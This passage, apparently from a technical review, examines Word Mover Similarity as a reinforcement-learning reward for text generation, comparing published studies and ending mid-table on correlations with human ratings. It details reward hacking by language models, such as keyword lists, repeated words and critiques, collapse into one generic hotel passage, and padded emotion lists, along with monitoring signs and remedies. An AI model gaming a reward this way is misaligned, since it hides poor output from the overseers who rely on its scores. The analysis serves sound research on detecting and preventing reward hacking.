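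Jangra and colleagues collected no human ratings, but they compare two summaries of a news story about a murdered student. The older system, with the ROUGE-L reward, produced the name "shao li", a mixture of the victim's name and her boyfriend's that appears nowhere in the article. Their own system, with the WMS reward, avoided this error. But the two systems differ in more than the reward, and the reward never trains the paraphraser, which writes the names. At most, the reward led the extractor to choose a sentence that was easier to rewrite correctly.

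They also remark that the reward "introduces a bias in the evaluation process", with the ROUGE-trained model doing better on ROUGE and the WMS-trained model doing better on WMS. They conclude that WMS is better for both training and evaluation, because overlap in meaning matters more than overlap in wording. That preference is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't support it, because a model trained on WMS will tend to score higher when WMS is the metric.

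They also argue that training on WMS keeps ROUGE high, while training on ROUGE doesn't keep WMS high. This would be a good reason to prefer WMS, since training on it would lose little on either score. The claim holds in the older system, where the ROUGE-L reward lowers the WMS score by about 5%. The asymmetry disappears in their own system, where the ROUGE-L reward lowers the WMS score by 0.3% and the WMS reward lowers the ROUGE-L score by 0.2%.

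### Image captions

O' Neill and Bollegala trained captioning models on two collections of photographs, Flickr30k with 30,000 images and the larger MSCOCO. Besides BLEU, ROUGE-L and WMD, they tried two sentence encoders as rewards, InferSent and Skip-thought. InferSent learned from sentence pairs that people had labelled by whether one follows from the other, and O' Neill and Bollegala tuned it further on human similarity ratings. Skip-thought learned without labels, by predicting the sentences next to a given one. The WMD score in the table is their version, with the sigmoid and the penalty for short captions.

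| Reward | Flickr30k: ROUGE-L | Flickr30k: WMD score | MSCOCO: ROUGE-L | MSCOCO: CIDEr | MSCOCO: WMD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.46 | 63.62 | 50.28 | 84.03 | 71.46 |
| BLEU | 32.93 | 72.70 | 52.01 | 93.41 | 73.09 |
| ROUGE-L | 33.67 | 70.08 | 55.25 | 95.51 | 72.65 |
| WMD | 30.76 | 73.40 | 52.05 | 98.46 | 78.42 |
| InferSent | 29.29 | 77.01 | 54.25 | 105.68 | 80.26 |
| Skip-thought | 25.36 | 75.18 | 52.71 | 105.08 | 80.21 |

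On Flickr30k, training on the WMD reward raised the WMD score by 9.78 points and lowered ROUGE-L by 0.70. Training on BLEU, which only counts matching words, raised the WMD score by 9.08. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from reinforcement learning on some sensible score, and it is little evidence that the model learned to paraphrase. BLEU and this WMD score also both penalize short captions, so part of the shared gain may come from caption length.

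The MSCOCO results are better for WMD. The BLEU reward raised the WMD score by only 1.63, against 6.96 for the WMD reward. The WMD reward also raised ROUGE-L and took CIDEr from 84 to 98, a larger CIDEr gain than the BLEU or ROUGE-L reward produced. CIDEr was not used as a reward, and it counts shared word sequences, so it is not designed to favor WMD. This is probably the best evidence from automatic metrics in the three studies that a word-mover reward can improve text on a metric other than its own. It is unclear why the two collections differ so much.

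On both collections, models trained with the sentence encoders as rewards got better WMD scores than those trained on WMD. Similarly, in Clark and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on SMS had the highest WMS, not the one trained on WMS. Training on a score evidently isn't always the best way to raise it. O' Neill and Bollegala note that their encoders can score unfinished captions, which might make it easier for the model to learn which words helped, but they didn't test that explanation.

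They also argue that these rewards lead to more varied captions, which is plausible, but they don't support this with a measure of variety. No people rated the captions.

### Grading a model by its own reward

Suppose a model writes 20 equally good summaries of an article, and their WMS differs only through accidents of wording. If those accidents follow a bell curve, the summary with the highest WMS will score about 1.9 standard deviations above the average. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times and builds the favoured accidents into the model. Before training, the accidents mostly cancel out in an average over many texts, but afterwards they all raise the score.

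In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured this problem, which they call metric interference, in machine translation. A model wrote 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and a program selected the best using a score such as COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings. In translation from English to Chinese, selecting with COMET raised COMET from 87.22 to 88.38, while BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. By a published rule of thumb, people should prefer a system with a COMET lead that large over 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues consider this an overestimate, because the rule assumes that COMET was not used to produce the text.

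They also compared scores sentence by sentence. For two models that hadn't used COMET, COMET and a score based on matching letter sequences agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. When COMET was used for selection, agreement fell to about 63%, and most of the disagreements were in COMET's favour. Comparing COMET with human ratings showed the same kind of distortion.

Grading with a different score only partly solves the problem. When Pombal and colleagues selected translations with BLEURT, another trained score, COMET became distorted too, though less. The correlation between BLEURT and COMET on single sentences was 0.75. In Clark and colleagues' data, WMS correlates almost as strongly with SMS and ROUGE-L. A high SMS is therefore weak evidence that training on WMS worked, and even ROUGE-L isn't fully independent of WMS.

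Training on a score may do less damage than selecting outputs with it. Pombal and colleagues expected this, and when they used scores only to choose training examples, the models improved on most of the other scores. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which optimizes the score much more strongly than a one-time choice of examples does.

Their remedy is to learn how the suspect score relates to other scores in text from models it hasn't influenced, use that relationship to predict the score for the affected model, and grade the model on the prediction. Clark and colleagues' results allow a crude version of this. From the starting model to the SMS model, ROUGE-L rises by 1.33 and WMS by 2.13. On a straight line between those two models, the WMS model's ROUGE-L of 34.97 corresponds to a WMS of about 14.57. Its actual WMS is 14.52, so there is no sign that training on WMS inflated it. The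 check is weak because SMS is closely related to WMS, and training on SMS may have inflated the SMS model's WMS.

The other two studies look less reassuring. In the older extractor, WMS rose but ROUGE-L didn't, and on Flickr30k the WMD score rose a lot while ROUGE-L fell. Inflated scores would produce this pattern, but so would good paraphrases that word matching misses. Someone would have to read the outputs alongside the article or picture to tell which happened, and no one did this in either study.

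A model's score on the reward it was trained with is still worth reporting, because if it doesn't rise, the training has failed and there is no point in asking whether the reward was a good one. A rise shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the text is better. The same problem arises when the reward is used to choose which version of a model to keep. Clark and colleagues did this, so the reward influenced their final model both in training and in selection.

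*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) uses an evaluation method worth copying. It uses one score only to select translations, then grades the selected translations with five other scores and, for English to Japanese, with human raters.

### Other uses and the lack of a modern replication

Two more studies from 2019 used WMD as one part of a larger reward. *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (2019) trained a model to convert restaurant reviews between negative and positive, and sentences between informal and formal. This task has no references, so the reward combined the WMD between the output and the original sentence with scores for style and fluency. Annotators gave the outputs between 4.96 and 5.33 out of 6 for keeping the meaning, but they rated only this system, and there is no version without WMD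 for comparison.

The study divides the negative distance by sentence length, which is odd because WMD is already an average over the words. At the same distance, a 20-word sentence loses half as much reward as a 10-word one.

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Graph-to-Sequence Model for Natural Question Generation*, Chen, Wu and Zaki (2019) used the same formula to train a model that writes questions about a passage. Their reward was BLEU plus 0.1 times the WMD part. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 18.02 to 18.30 in their best system and by 0.37 to 0.53 in three others. They never tried BLEU or the WMD part alone as the reward.

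The WMD part of the reward was also very small. If two ten-word questions are at distances of 1 and 3 from the reference, it changes their relative reward by 0.02, while BLEU can range from 0 to 1. WMD may have mattered mainly when none of a question's four-word sequences matched the reference. Unless the program smooths BLEU, it is then 0, and only WMD distinguishes bad questions from each other.

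Later work has kept the idea of moving words through embedding space but not this reward. *Nested-Wasserstein Self-Imitation Learning for Sequence Generation* (2020) uses a related transport distance to guide a model with its own best past outputs. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the distance between the word probabilities of the model in training and those of its starting point as a penalty for drifting away, alongside a separate reward.

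*Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) uses a score like BERTScore to reward outputs that preserve meaning. The score matches words in one direction only, from the output to the original sentence, so an output can leave out part of the original without losing any of this reward.

No one seems to have published a study that trains a current large language model on WMS or its generalized form. The experiments above all used recurrent networks to write the text. Modern models write far better summaries even before this training, so the gains and problems may not carry over. Li and colleagues came close with GRPO experiments whose rewards included PrefBERT, a scorer they trained themselves, but not WMS.

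## How a model can earn the reward with bad text

Word Mover's Distance (WMD) depends only on each word's share of the text and where the words lie in embedding space. An alphabetical list of a reference's words, with the stop words removed, therefore has a WMD of 0 from the reference and earns the maximum Word Mover Similarity (WMS) of 1. A model can't copy the reference because it has only the article, but it can learn which words a reference is likely to contain, and the reward is no higher if it forms them into sentences.

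### Changes that barely affect the score

The table gives the full scores from the test in which Clark and colleagues rearranged or repeated phrases in a human-written summary. The summary is about a man in Massachusetts who sells boxes of snow online, and in the repetitive version he "is selling snow is selling snow online". ROUGE-L is multiplied by 100 and the other scores by 1,000. Sentence Mover's Similarity (SMS) moves sentences, and S+WMS moves sentences and words together.

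| Version | ROUGE-L | WMS | SMS | S+WMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.30 | 57.85 | 99.98 | 24.06 |
| Phrases moved | 31.44 | 57.85 | 99.98 | 24.06 |
| Phrases repeated | 35.07 | 57.31 | 89.40 | 22.81 |

Ignoring word order is an advantage here, because the rearranged summary is as good as the original. But with fixed embeddings, WMS also ignores changes of order that reverse the meaning, so "Police shot the man" and "The man shot police" earn the same reward. Other scores can tell such texts apart. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on people's choices between summaries. When they reversed the roles of the people in a reference summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. If the reversal only exchanges two names, WMS always gives both versions the same score.

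Repeating an entire summary has no effect on WMS at all. Every word count doubles and so does the total, so the shares stay the same. For partial repetition, call the original text A and the added words E, and let f be the fraction of the new text that E makes up. The distance to any reference then changes by at most

$$f \times \text{WMD}(A, E)$$

In Clark and colleagues' repetitive version, roughly a third of the content words are duplicates, but they come from all over the summary, so E is close to A. The distance to the reference rises only from 2.850 to 2.859. For SMS, the distance rises by 0.11, about twelve times as much. But like word mover similarity, SMS doesn't change if a summary repeats every sentence equally often.

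Stop words don't affect the reward either, so a model can leave out every "the" or write fifty of them. Some stop words also carry meaning. A common English list from Snowball, a project that makes software for processing words, includes "no", "nor", "not", "before", "after", "up" and "down". With this list, "Police found no weapon" has a WMS of 1 when the reference is "Police found the weapon". Other lists differ, and some are inconsistent, containing "hasn't" but not "hadn't". Clark and colleagues don't say which list they used. Anyone who trains on WMS should first read the list and remove the words that can reverse a sentence's meaning.

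### Small errors with large consequences

If the model replaces one of a summary's n content words with a word at distance c, the replacement affects 1/n of the mass, so the WMD changes by at most c/n. With 30 content words and a distance of 6, which is within the range that Clark and colleagues illustrate, the change is at most 0.2. By comparison, the distances of their two example summaries, about the Baltimore police and the chocolate bars, differ by 1.44. So a single wrong word has little effect on the reward, however serious the error, and a slightly better match elsewhere offsets it.

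The distance c is also a poor guide to how serious an error is. Opposites such as "rise" and "fall" often have nearby embeddings because they appear in similar contexts. So do the names of two senators or two days of the week. A model that writes "Thursday" for "Tuesday" may lose less reward than one that replaces a common word with an unusual synonym.

The machine-written summary about the Baltimore police has this kind of error. It says six officers "have been suspended with pay", while the reference says "without pay". Its WMS was still in the top quarter of the 2,085 summaries that Clark and colleagues scored. If their stop list contained both "with" and "without", the error had no effect on WMS. The summary also reports twice that the police commissioner won't resign. Human judges gave it 0 on a scale from -1 to 1.

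ROUGE-L put the same summary in the bottom quarter, but mostly because the summary reworded and reordered the reference. A single "without" counts for little in ROUGE-L too. Clark and colleagues rightly remark that exact word matching can be important for factual correctness, but a matching score would catch such errors only if it gave the decisive words much more weight than the rest. Learned scores can have a similar weakness. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, cite a case study in which the translation score COMET was insensitive to numbers and names.

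Sometimes the reference is flawed. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers gave the first three sentences of a CNN/Daily Mail article an average rating of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for its reference summary. They examined the 20 cases, out of 143, where the gap was 3 points or more. In 10 of these, the reference contained information that wasn't in the article, and in 13 it left out a key point, probably because editors wrote the references for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that learns to imitate such references can earn a higher reward by adding details that the article doesn't support.

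### Why greedy matching pays for repeated words

No published study appears to have trained a model on WMS alone until its text broke down. The earlier experiments all had some safeguard. Clark and colleagues kept a likelihood term in the loss, Jangra and colleagues trained only sentence selection, and O' Neill and Bollegala added a penalty for short captions. These models still wrote readable text, but the safeguards make that weak evidence that WMS is safe by itself. The best available evidence comes from related rewards.

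BERTScore, the most similar metric, matches words greedily. It pairs each word with its most similar counterpart, even if other words have already been paired with that counterpart. The table shows the effect of repeating "schools" in the generated headline "Schools shut" when the reference is "Snow closes schools" and the words have the same positions as before. The greedy distance is the average distance from each generated word to the nearest reference word.

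| Copies of "schools" | Greedy distance | WMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

Each extra copy of "schools" matches the reference's "schools" perfectly, so the greedy average keeps rising. BERTScore also compares in the other direction, from each reference word to the nearest generated word, but repetition doesn't change that part of the score, so the combined score keeps rising too.

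With WMD, the reference's "schools" can take in only a third of the mass, and any surplus has to move to another word. The second copy still helps, because its surplus goes to "snow", which is only 0.5 away. From the third copy on, some of the surplus has to go to "closes", at a distance of 1.5, and the total distance increases. So transport limits the gain from repetition but doesn't remove it. A model might, for example, repeat a person's name until the name's share of the text matches its share in the reference.

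Jin and Gildea, in *Rewarding Semantic Similarity under Optimized Alignments for AMR-to-Text Generation* (2022), compared these ways of pairing words as rewards. Their task was to turn a graph of a sentence's meaning back into a sentence. They used a 60-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained language model, and the same self-critical training as Clark and colleagues, with a weight of 0.3 on the reward and 0.7 on the likelihood loss. Besides greedy matching and transport, they tried one-to-one matching, in which each word can pair with at most one word in the other sentence. BLEURT in the table is a metric trained on human ratings.

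| Training | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 36.37 | 56.30 |
| BLEU as reward | 37.06 | 56.08 |
| Greedy matching | 36.06 | 55.45 |
| Transport | 36.91 | 55.96 |
| One-to-one matching | 37.65 | 57.01 |

Greedy matching did worse than no reward, and one-to-one matching did best on both scores, which fits the argument about repetition. The results for transport are less clear, because it beat likelihood training on BLEU but was slightly behind on BLEURT. The differences are only about a point, and Jin and Gildea didn't count repetitions. They point to one output of the greedy-trained model that repeats "bacterium", but the one-to-one model's version of that sentence also contains it twice, and the reference has "bacteria" twice. Greedy matching's lower scores may therefore have a cause other than repetition.

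Other results with greedy matching are mixed. Jin and Gildea cite a 2019 experiment by Siyao Li and colleagues in which training summarization models on BERTScore made them less repetitive. They also cite a 2021 translation study by Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, in which training on BERTScore raised BERTScore but lowered BLEU, and the models overfitted after a few epochs. A 2019 translation system by Wieting and colleagues compared sentence embeddings instead of words and needed a length penalty to limit repetition.

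### Texts that score well against any reference

Yan and colleagues trained translation models on several scores in turn and measured how the other scores changed. The model produced 12 candidate translations of each source sentence, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. In English-to-German translation, training on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 15% while BLEU fell to zero.

The model had learned to produce a text that BLEURT rates highly whatever the reference is. Of the 3,003 translations in the test set, 1,075 were one of two nearly identical German passages praising a hotel's location and helpful staff. The hotel text had a BLEURT score of 0.90 even when the reference was just the letter "a". Training on BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, led to outputs that repeat "Mallorca!" a dozen times or more.

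Yan and colleagues traced the hotel text to the training data, which contains many hotel reviews. Such sentences are easy for the translation model to produce, and BLEURT was trained partly on data from the same source. Training on BLEURT did not cause this collapse when the model translated into English. Training on BERTScore was stable in every direction, although it also had less opportunity to fail. From English to German, BERTScore rose by only 0.7% and peaked after 100 steps, while BLEURT kept rising for 5,750.

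WMS has no trained component that could develop a taste for hotel reviews. Its formula also limits how well a universal text can do. WMD satisfies the triangle inequality, so for any text A and any two references,

$$\text{WMD}(A, R_1) + \text{WMD}(A, R_2) \ge \text{WMD}(R_1, R_2)$$

If the WMD between two references is 6, every text is at least 3 away from one of them. With exp(-WMD) as the score, no text can therefore score above about 0.05 against both.

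This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because Clark and colleagues' model started at a distance of about 4.34 from its references. A generic text at a distance of 3 or 4 from every reference would beat many genuine summaries. Vectors of unequal length make this more likely. Two unrelated words whose vectors have length 5 and are at right angles are 7.1 apart. A word with a vector of length 1 is at most 6 away from either of them, whatever it means, and 5.1 away if its vector is at right angles to both. A model that cannot predict what the reference contains could therefore gain by choosing words with short vectors. Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes this advantage. An easy test for the problem before training is to score one bland summary against a few thousand references and compare its average with the model's.

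### ROUGE under heavy optimization

A score can also fail without a universal text. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE with best-of-N sampling. They sampled N summaries of a Reddit post, with N up to 2,048, kept the one with the highest ROUGE, and had people compare it with the reference. As N grew, people's preference for the chosen summaries peaked early and then declined. When the researchers used their reward models to choose the summaries instead, preference peaked later and much higher.

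ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with the labelers' choice between two summaries about 57% of the time when both came from models trained only on likelihood, but about 50% of the time, which is chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback. That model had never trained on ROUGE, so reward hacking doesn't explain the decline. A word-matching score can therefore provide some guidance early in training and stop being useful as the text improves.

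Reward models also fail if a generator is optimized against them heavily enough. Light optimization against an early reward model produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimization, the summaries got worse while their predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were the opposite of human preferences.

Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N can. A standard measure of this distance is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of the texts the model writes. For best-of-N it is log N - (N - 1)/N, which is 6.6 for the best of 2,048. The most heavily trained model in the reward-model experiment reached about 250.

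No one seems to have run the best-of-N test on WMS, though it requires no training. The test uses only the ranking of the samples, so a single run would cover every choice of the parameters a and b.

### Repeated critiques and lists of emotions

Two papers from 2026 describe reward hacking with similarity rewards and current language models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to compare two answers to a question and explain what is wrong with them. Part of the reward was the similarity between the model's critiques and a person's. Another language model measured this similarity by extracting the points in each critique and comparing them.

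The first reward was recall, the share of the person's points that the model also made. The model learned to produce too many critiques, because an extra one could raise recall but never lower it. The next reward was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match the person's. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its responses grew very long and the similarity reward rose, while its accuracy at choosing the better answer fell. The scoring model was then told to check for repeated arguments first.

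Before training, recall looked like a better measure than F1. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand and had the strongest scoring model compare all the points. Recall then identified the sound critiques with 94% accuracy, and F1 with 86%. A score that judges existing text well can still be easy to exploit, because training produces texts that weren't in the test.

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The score groups words by meaning, so synonyms don't count against the model, and each additional word is another chance to match the correct answer. The model learned to list many emotion words. WMS is less vulnerable to this because every unrelated word takes up a share of the mass and has to travel far. But synonyms of a word in the reference travel only a short distance, so a summary that says everything three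 times in different words would lose little of its score.

### Signs to watch during training

The clearest warning is a reward that keeps rising while an independent score or human rating falls. This divergence was obvious in Yan and colleagues' experiments. The independent score must not share the reward's weaknesses. Yan and colleagues found that scores built on the same pretrained model tend to rise and fall together, and they note that their method can't detect a defect that all the scores share. SMS and BERTScore with fixed embeddings are therefore poor checks on WMS. ROUGE-L at least responds to word order. Checking the summary's probability under a separate language model would also expose a list of keywords, but it would miss fluent falsehoods.

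Length and repetition are even easier to monitor. Useful measures include the average length relative to the reference, the share of three-word sequences that occur more than once in a summary, and the proportion of stop words. The reward ignores stop words, and their proportion would drop sharply if the model started writing keyword lists. Repetition across summaries of different articles also matters. Yan and colleagues measured the entropy of a translation model's outputs, which is 11.55 bits if all 3,003 translations are different. The entropy fell to 6.58 bits when BLEURT was the reward.

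None of these figures would reveal errors like the one about officers being suspended without pay, or the false claim that Priscilla Presley was getting married. Someone has to regularly read a sample of summaries next to the articles to find them.

### Remedies

The best-supported remedy is to keep the model close to ordinary text. Clark and colleagues mixed in the likelihood loss for that purpose, and Yan and colleagues tested the same remedy on the BLEURT collapse. As they gave the likelihood loss more weight, the damage to the other scores disappeared, and the best results came with a weight of 0.4 or 0.6 on the reward. Clark and colleagues put a weight of 0.97 on the reward, but WMS values are so small that the likelihood term still had a strong influence, so the weights in the two papers aren't comparable.

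Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty instead, which subtracts from the reward when the model makes a text more probable than the starting model did:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here r is the original reward, π(y) is the probability of summary y under the model in training, π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximizes the average of R gives each summary a probability proportional to

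$$\pi_0(y)\, e^{r/\beta}$$

This formula shows that the penalty makes up for WMS ignoring word order. A fluent summary and a scrambled version of it have the same r, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the starting model, which strongly favours the fluent one. The penalty also limits the effect of the reward. WMS lies between 0 and 1, so with β = 0.05, the reward can increase the probability of one text relative to another by a factor of at most e²⁰, or about 500 million. A scrambled 56-word summary would usually need a far larger increase to become a likely output.

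But the penalty can't correct the starting model's factual errors, because it preserves what that model has learned without adding information about the article. If the starting model is as likely to write "with pay" as "without pay", and the two phrases earn nearly the same reward, the trained model will also write them about equally often.

There is also direct evidence that combining scores helps. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT and BERTScore together, the entropy of the outputs returned to 11.55 bits and COMET improved. Combining BLEURT with COMET also worked. A text that exploits one score's defect often does badly on another. For WMS, the natural choice of second score is one that depends on word order, such as ROUGE-2.

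Length penalties are simple and seem to have few drawbacks. Lian and colleagues tried three. When an answer has more words (m) than the correct one (k), each penalty multiplies the reward by one of the following factors.

| Factor | Value for m = 6, k = 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log k / log m | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| k / m | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (m - k + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |

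All three length penalties stopped the overlong answers, and even the strictest lowered the score by only 0.8 points. But the strictest also made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. The factor k/m would suit WMS, since a summary pasted twice would then earn half the reward. The brevity penalty that O'Neill and Bollegala used wouldn't help here because it applies only to captions shorter than the reference. Length penalties also don't stop a model from repeating itself within the permitted length, so repeated phrases need a separate deduction.

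A more targeted approach is to give credit for each part of the reference only once. One-to-one matching does this for words, and it did better than both greedy matching and transport in Jin and Gildea's results. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that do household tasks in a simulation or shop on a website. It compares the steps of a failed attempt with those of a successful one. A step earns credit only if it resembles a successful step that comes after every one already matched, so repeating the same action earns nothing. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on the household tasks was 93.7%, compared with 86.7% for the method it builds on. That gain comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the rule against repeated credit contributed. For summaries, requiring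 matches to move forward through the reference would also penalize harmless changes of order.

A reward that credits each item only once doesn't guarantee good prose. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a model that had to write scientific abstracts with eight required properties, such as the research area and the organism studied. The model learned to write one very short sentence that mentioned all eight, and it scored 8 out of 8. The reward checked each property separately but didn't check length, detail or style.

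The obvious way to catch factual errors is to also check the summary against the article, for instance with a model that judges whether the article supports each sentence. None of the studies above tested this together with a similarity reward. WMS never uses the article, so it can't distinguish a correct detail from an invented one unless the reference mentions it. A consistency check would also counteract references that contain unsupported information. But the checker would be another learned score, and training might exploit its weaknesses as it did BLEURT's. Requiring a summary to pass the check before it earns any similarity reward would at least prevent a close match to the reference from making up for a false statement.

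Early stopping is useful with any of these measures. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, quality rose before it fell, so a version of the model from near the peak is better than either the first or the last. Researchers have to choose that version using human ratings or an independent score, because choosing by the reward itself, as Clark and colleagues did, could select a hacked model over a good one. Early stopping also doesn't undo damage that begins at once. The BLEURT-trained model's BLEU and BERTScore were already falling before it collapsed. WMS is bounded by construction, which prevents extreme values but solves none of these problems, since the alphabetical list of the reference's words still scores 1.

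## How well the score tracks human judgements of summaries

Even if a text generator doesn't exploit a reward, the reward can still fail by not scoring the better of two ordinary summaries higher. Researchers test for this by automatically scoring summaries that people have rated and measuring how closely the two rankings agree.

### Rank correlation and its levels

Spearman's rank correlation compares positions in the two rankings. If summary i is $d_i$ places apart in the two rankings of n summaries, and there are no ties, then

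$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for opposite ones. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If people rank four summaries A, B, C, D and the score ranks them B, A, C, D, Spearman's correlation is 0.8. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so tau is 0.67. Without ties, the chance that the score is higher for the summary people prefer in a randomly chosen pair is (1 + tau)/2, which is 5/6 here.

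It also matters what is being ranked. Let $m_{ij}$ be the score of system j's summary of article i, $h_{ij}$ its human rating, and K either kind of correlation. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, distinguish two levels:

$$K_{\text{summary}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big([m_{i1},\dots,m_{iJ}],\,[h_{i1},\dots,h_{iJ}]\big)$$

$$K_{\text{system}} = K\big([\bar m_1,\dots,\bar m_J],\,[\bar h_1,\dots,\bar h_J]\big)$$

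The summary-level correlation measures how well the score ranks the different summaries of each article, averaged over the articles. The system-level correlation measures how well it ranks the systems by their average scores over all the articles. A score can do well at the system level and still be useless as a reward. If three systems differ greatly in quality, a score might order their averages correctly but do no better than chance at choosing between two summaries by the same system.

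Reinforcement learning has to choose among a single model's samples, so the relevant figure is the summary-level correlation within those samples. Published studies nearly always compare different systems, whose outputs vary more. Stiennon and colleagues' test of ROUGE is a rare exception. They found that ROUGE's agreement with people fell from 57% to chance as the models improved. There seems to be no equivalent test for Word Mover Similarity (WMS).

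### What a correlation of 0.18 means

Clark and colleagues tested their scores on summaries generated by four neural models from CNN/Daily Mail articles. Annotators in an earlier project had rated the summaries from -1 to 1. Clark and colleagues kept the 2,085 summaries with at least two ratings and averaged each summary's ratings. They also used 1,088 essays that tenth-grade students had written about a reading passage. Graders had marked these essays from 0 to 3, and the scores compared each one with a top-scoring sample essay.

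The table gives Spearman correlations with the GloVe embeddings. SMS is Sentence Mover's Similarity, and S+WMS moves words and sentences together.

| Score | Summaries | Chance of picking the better summary | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.117 | 54% | 0.441 |
| WMS | 0.180 | 56% | 0.429 |
| SMS | 0.258 | 59% | 0.457 |
| S+WMS | 0.214 | 57% | 0.488 |

The percentages are a conversion, not something Clark and colleagues measured. If scores and ratings jointly follow a bell curve, the chance is

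$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

WMS would score the better of two summaries higher about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing and 54 for ROUGE-L. The correlation is small but above zero, since its standard error with 2,085 summaries is about 0.02. The improvement over ROUGE-L is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

Every score did much better on the essays, but WMS was slightly behind ROUGE-L. Student essays probably vary more in quality than the summaries, which makes them easier to rank. The graders could also see the reference essay.

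Noise in the ratings lowers all these correlations. If only half of the variation in the averaged ratings reflected real differences in quality, a correlation of 0.18 with the ratings would correspond to a correlation of about 0.25 with quality itself. That would raise the chance of a correct choice to about 59%.

Clark and colleagues also measured the correlation over all the summaries at once, so their figure mixes comparisons within an article with comparisons between articles. This could make the figure too low, because some references are far from every summary, which adds differences in WMS unrelated to quality. It could also make the figure too high, because WMS may separate the weakest of the four models from the others, which doesn't help in choosing between two samples from one model.

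They concluded that "automatic metrics should not replace human evaluations", but thought the scores could be used as a substitute during development and as a reward. In their view, a score that correlates weakly with human judgements could still be a useful training signal.

### Later tests of word-mover scores

Zhao and colleagues tested MoverScore, which uses contextual embeddings, on summaries from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC) competitions. Each of the 92 topics had ten news articles, four reference summaries and more than 50 machine summaries. On the 2008 data, the Spearman correlation with ratings of overall quality was 0.604 for the best single-word version of MoverScore, 0.578 for ROUGE-1 and 0.549 for Word Mover's Distance (WMD) with word2vec embeddings. The three metrics ranked in the same order on the 2009 data.

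The version with fixed embeddings is the closest to the rewards that Clark and colleagues and Jangra and colleagues used, and it did worse than counting words. Most of MoverScore's advantage came from using BERT and training it further on sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between GloVe and ELMo. The two studies also disagree about whether moving words or moving sentences works better. Moving words did better in Zhao and colleagues' test, but they represented each whole text by a single vector, which discards more information than SMS does.

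The correlations near 0.6 come from easier data than the 0.18. Four references give a good summary more chances to match, and the competition entries ranged from poor to decent. Zhao and colleagues also tested several scores on short replies about hotels and restaurants, generated from structured data, and none reached even a moderate correlation. They suspected that the embeddings represent names and numbers badly, which could also be a problem for news summaries.

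Bhandari and colleagues checked whether the competition results hold for newer systems. They collected summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 25 systems, 11 that copy sentences and 14 that write their own. They split each reference into short facts, about 10.5 per reference on average, and crowd workers marked which facts each summary contained. For a report on a football match, they split the reference into 13 facts, such as "Bayern Munich won 6 - 1", and the summary by BART, a pretrained model from 2019, contained seven.

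MoverScore and a measure based on word pairs had been the best scores on the competition data. On the new data, MoverScore was significantly worse than ROUGE-2 at ranking systems, and its correlation with the human scores was only about 0.1 for systems that copy sentences. The ROUGE scores were better than all the others, including WMS and SMS, at ranking individual summaries. Clark and colleagues found the opposite on the same news collection.

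Differences in how people scored the summaries may explain part of the reversal. Bhandari and colleagues' workers counted facts from the reference, which are easy to find in a summary that repeats the reference's wording. A readable summary with different facts would score badly. Clark and colleagues used general ratings, which clumsy repetition lowers. Neither study is clearly the better guide for choosing a reward, but together they give little reason to think that WMS is reliably more accurate than ROUGE.

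### Coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance

A single rating may not show which qualities of a summary a score tracks. In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts rated summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. They rated coherence (whether the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the summary picks the important content). The table gives system-level Kendall's tau, with 11 references per article. Density, which uses no reference, measures the length of the passages a summary copies from the article.

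| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoverScore | 0.19 | -0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
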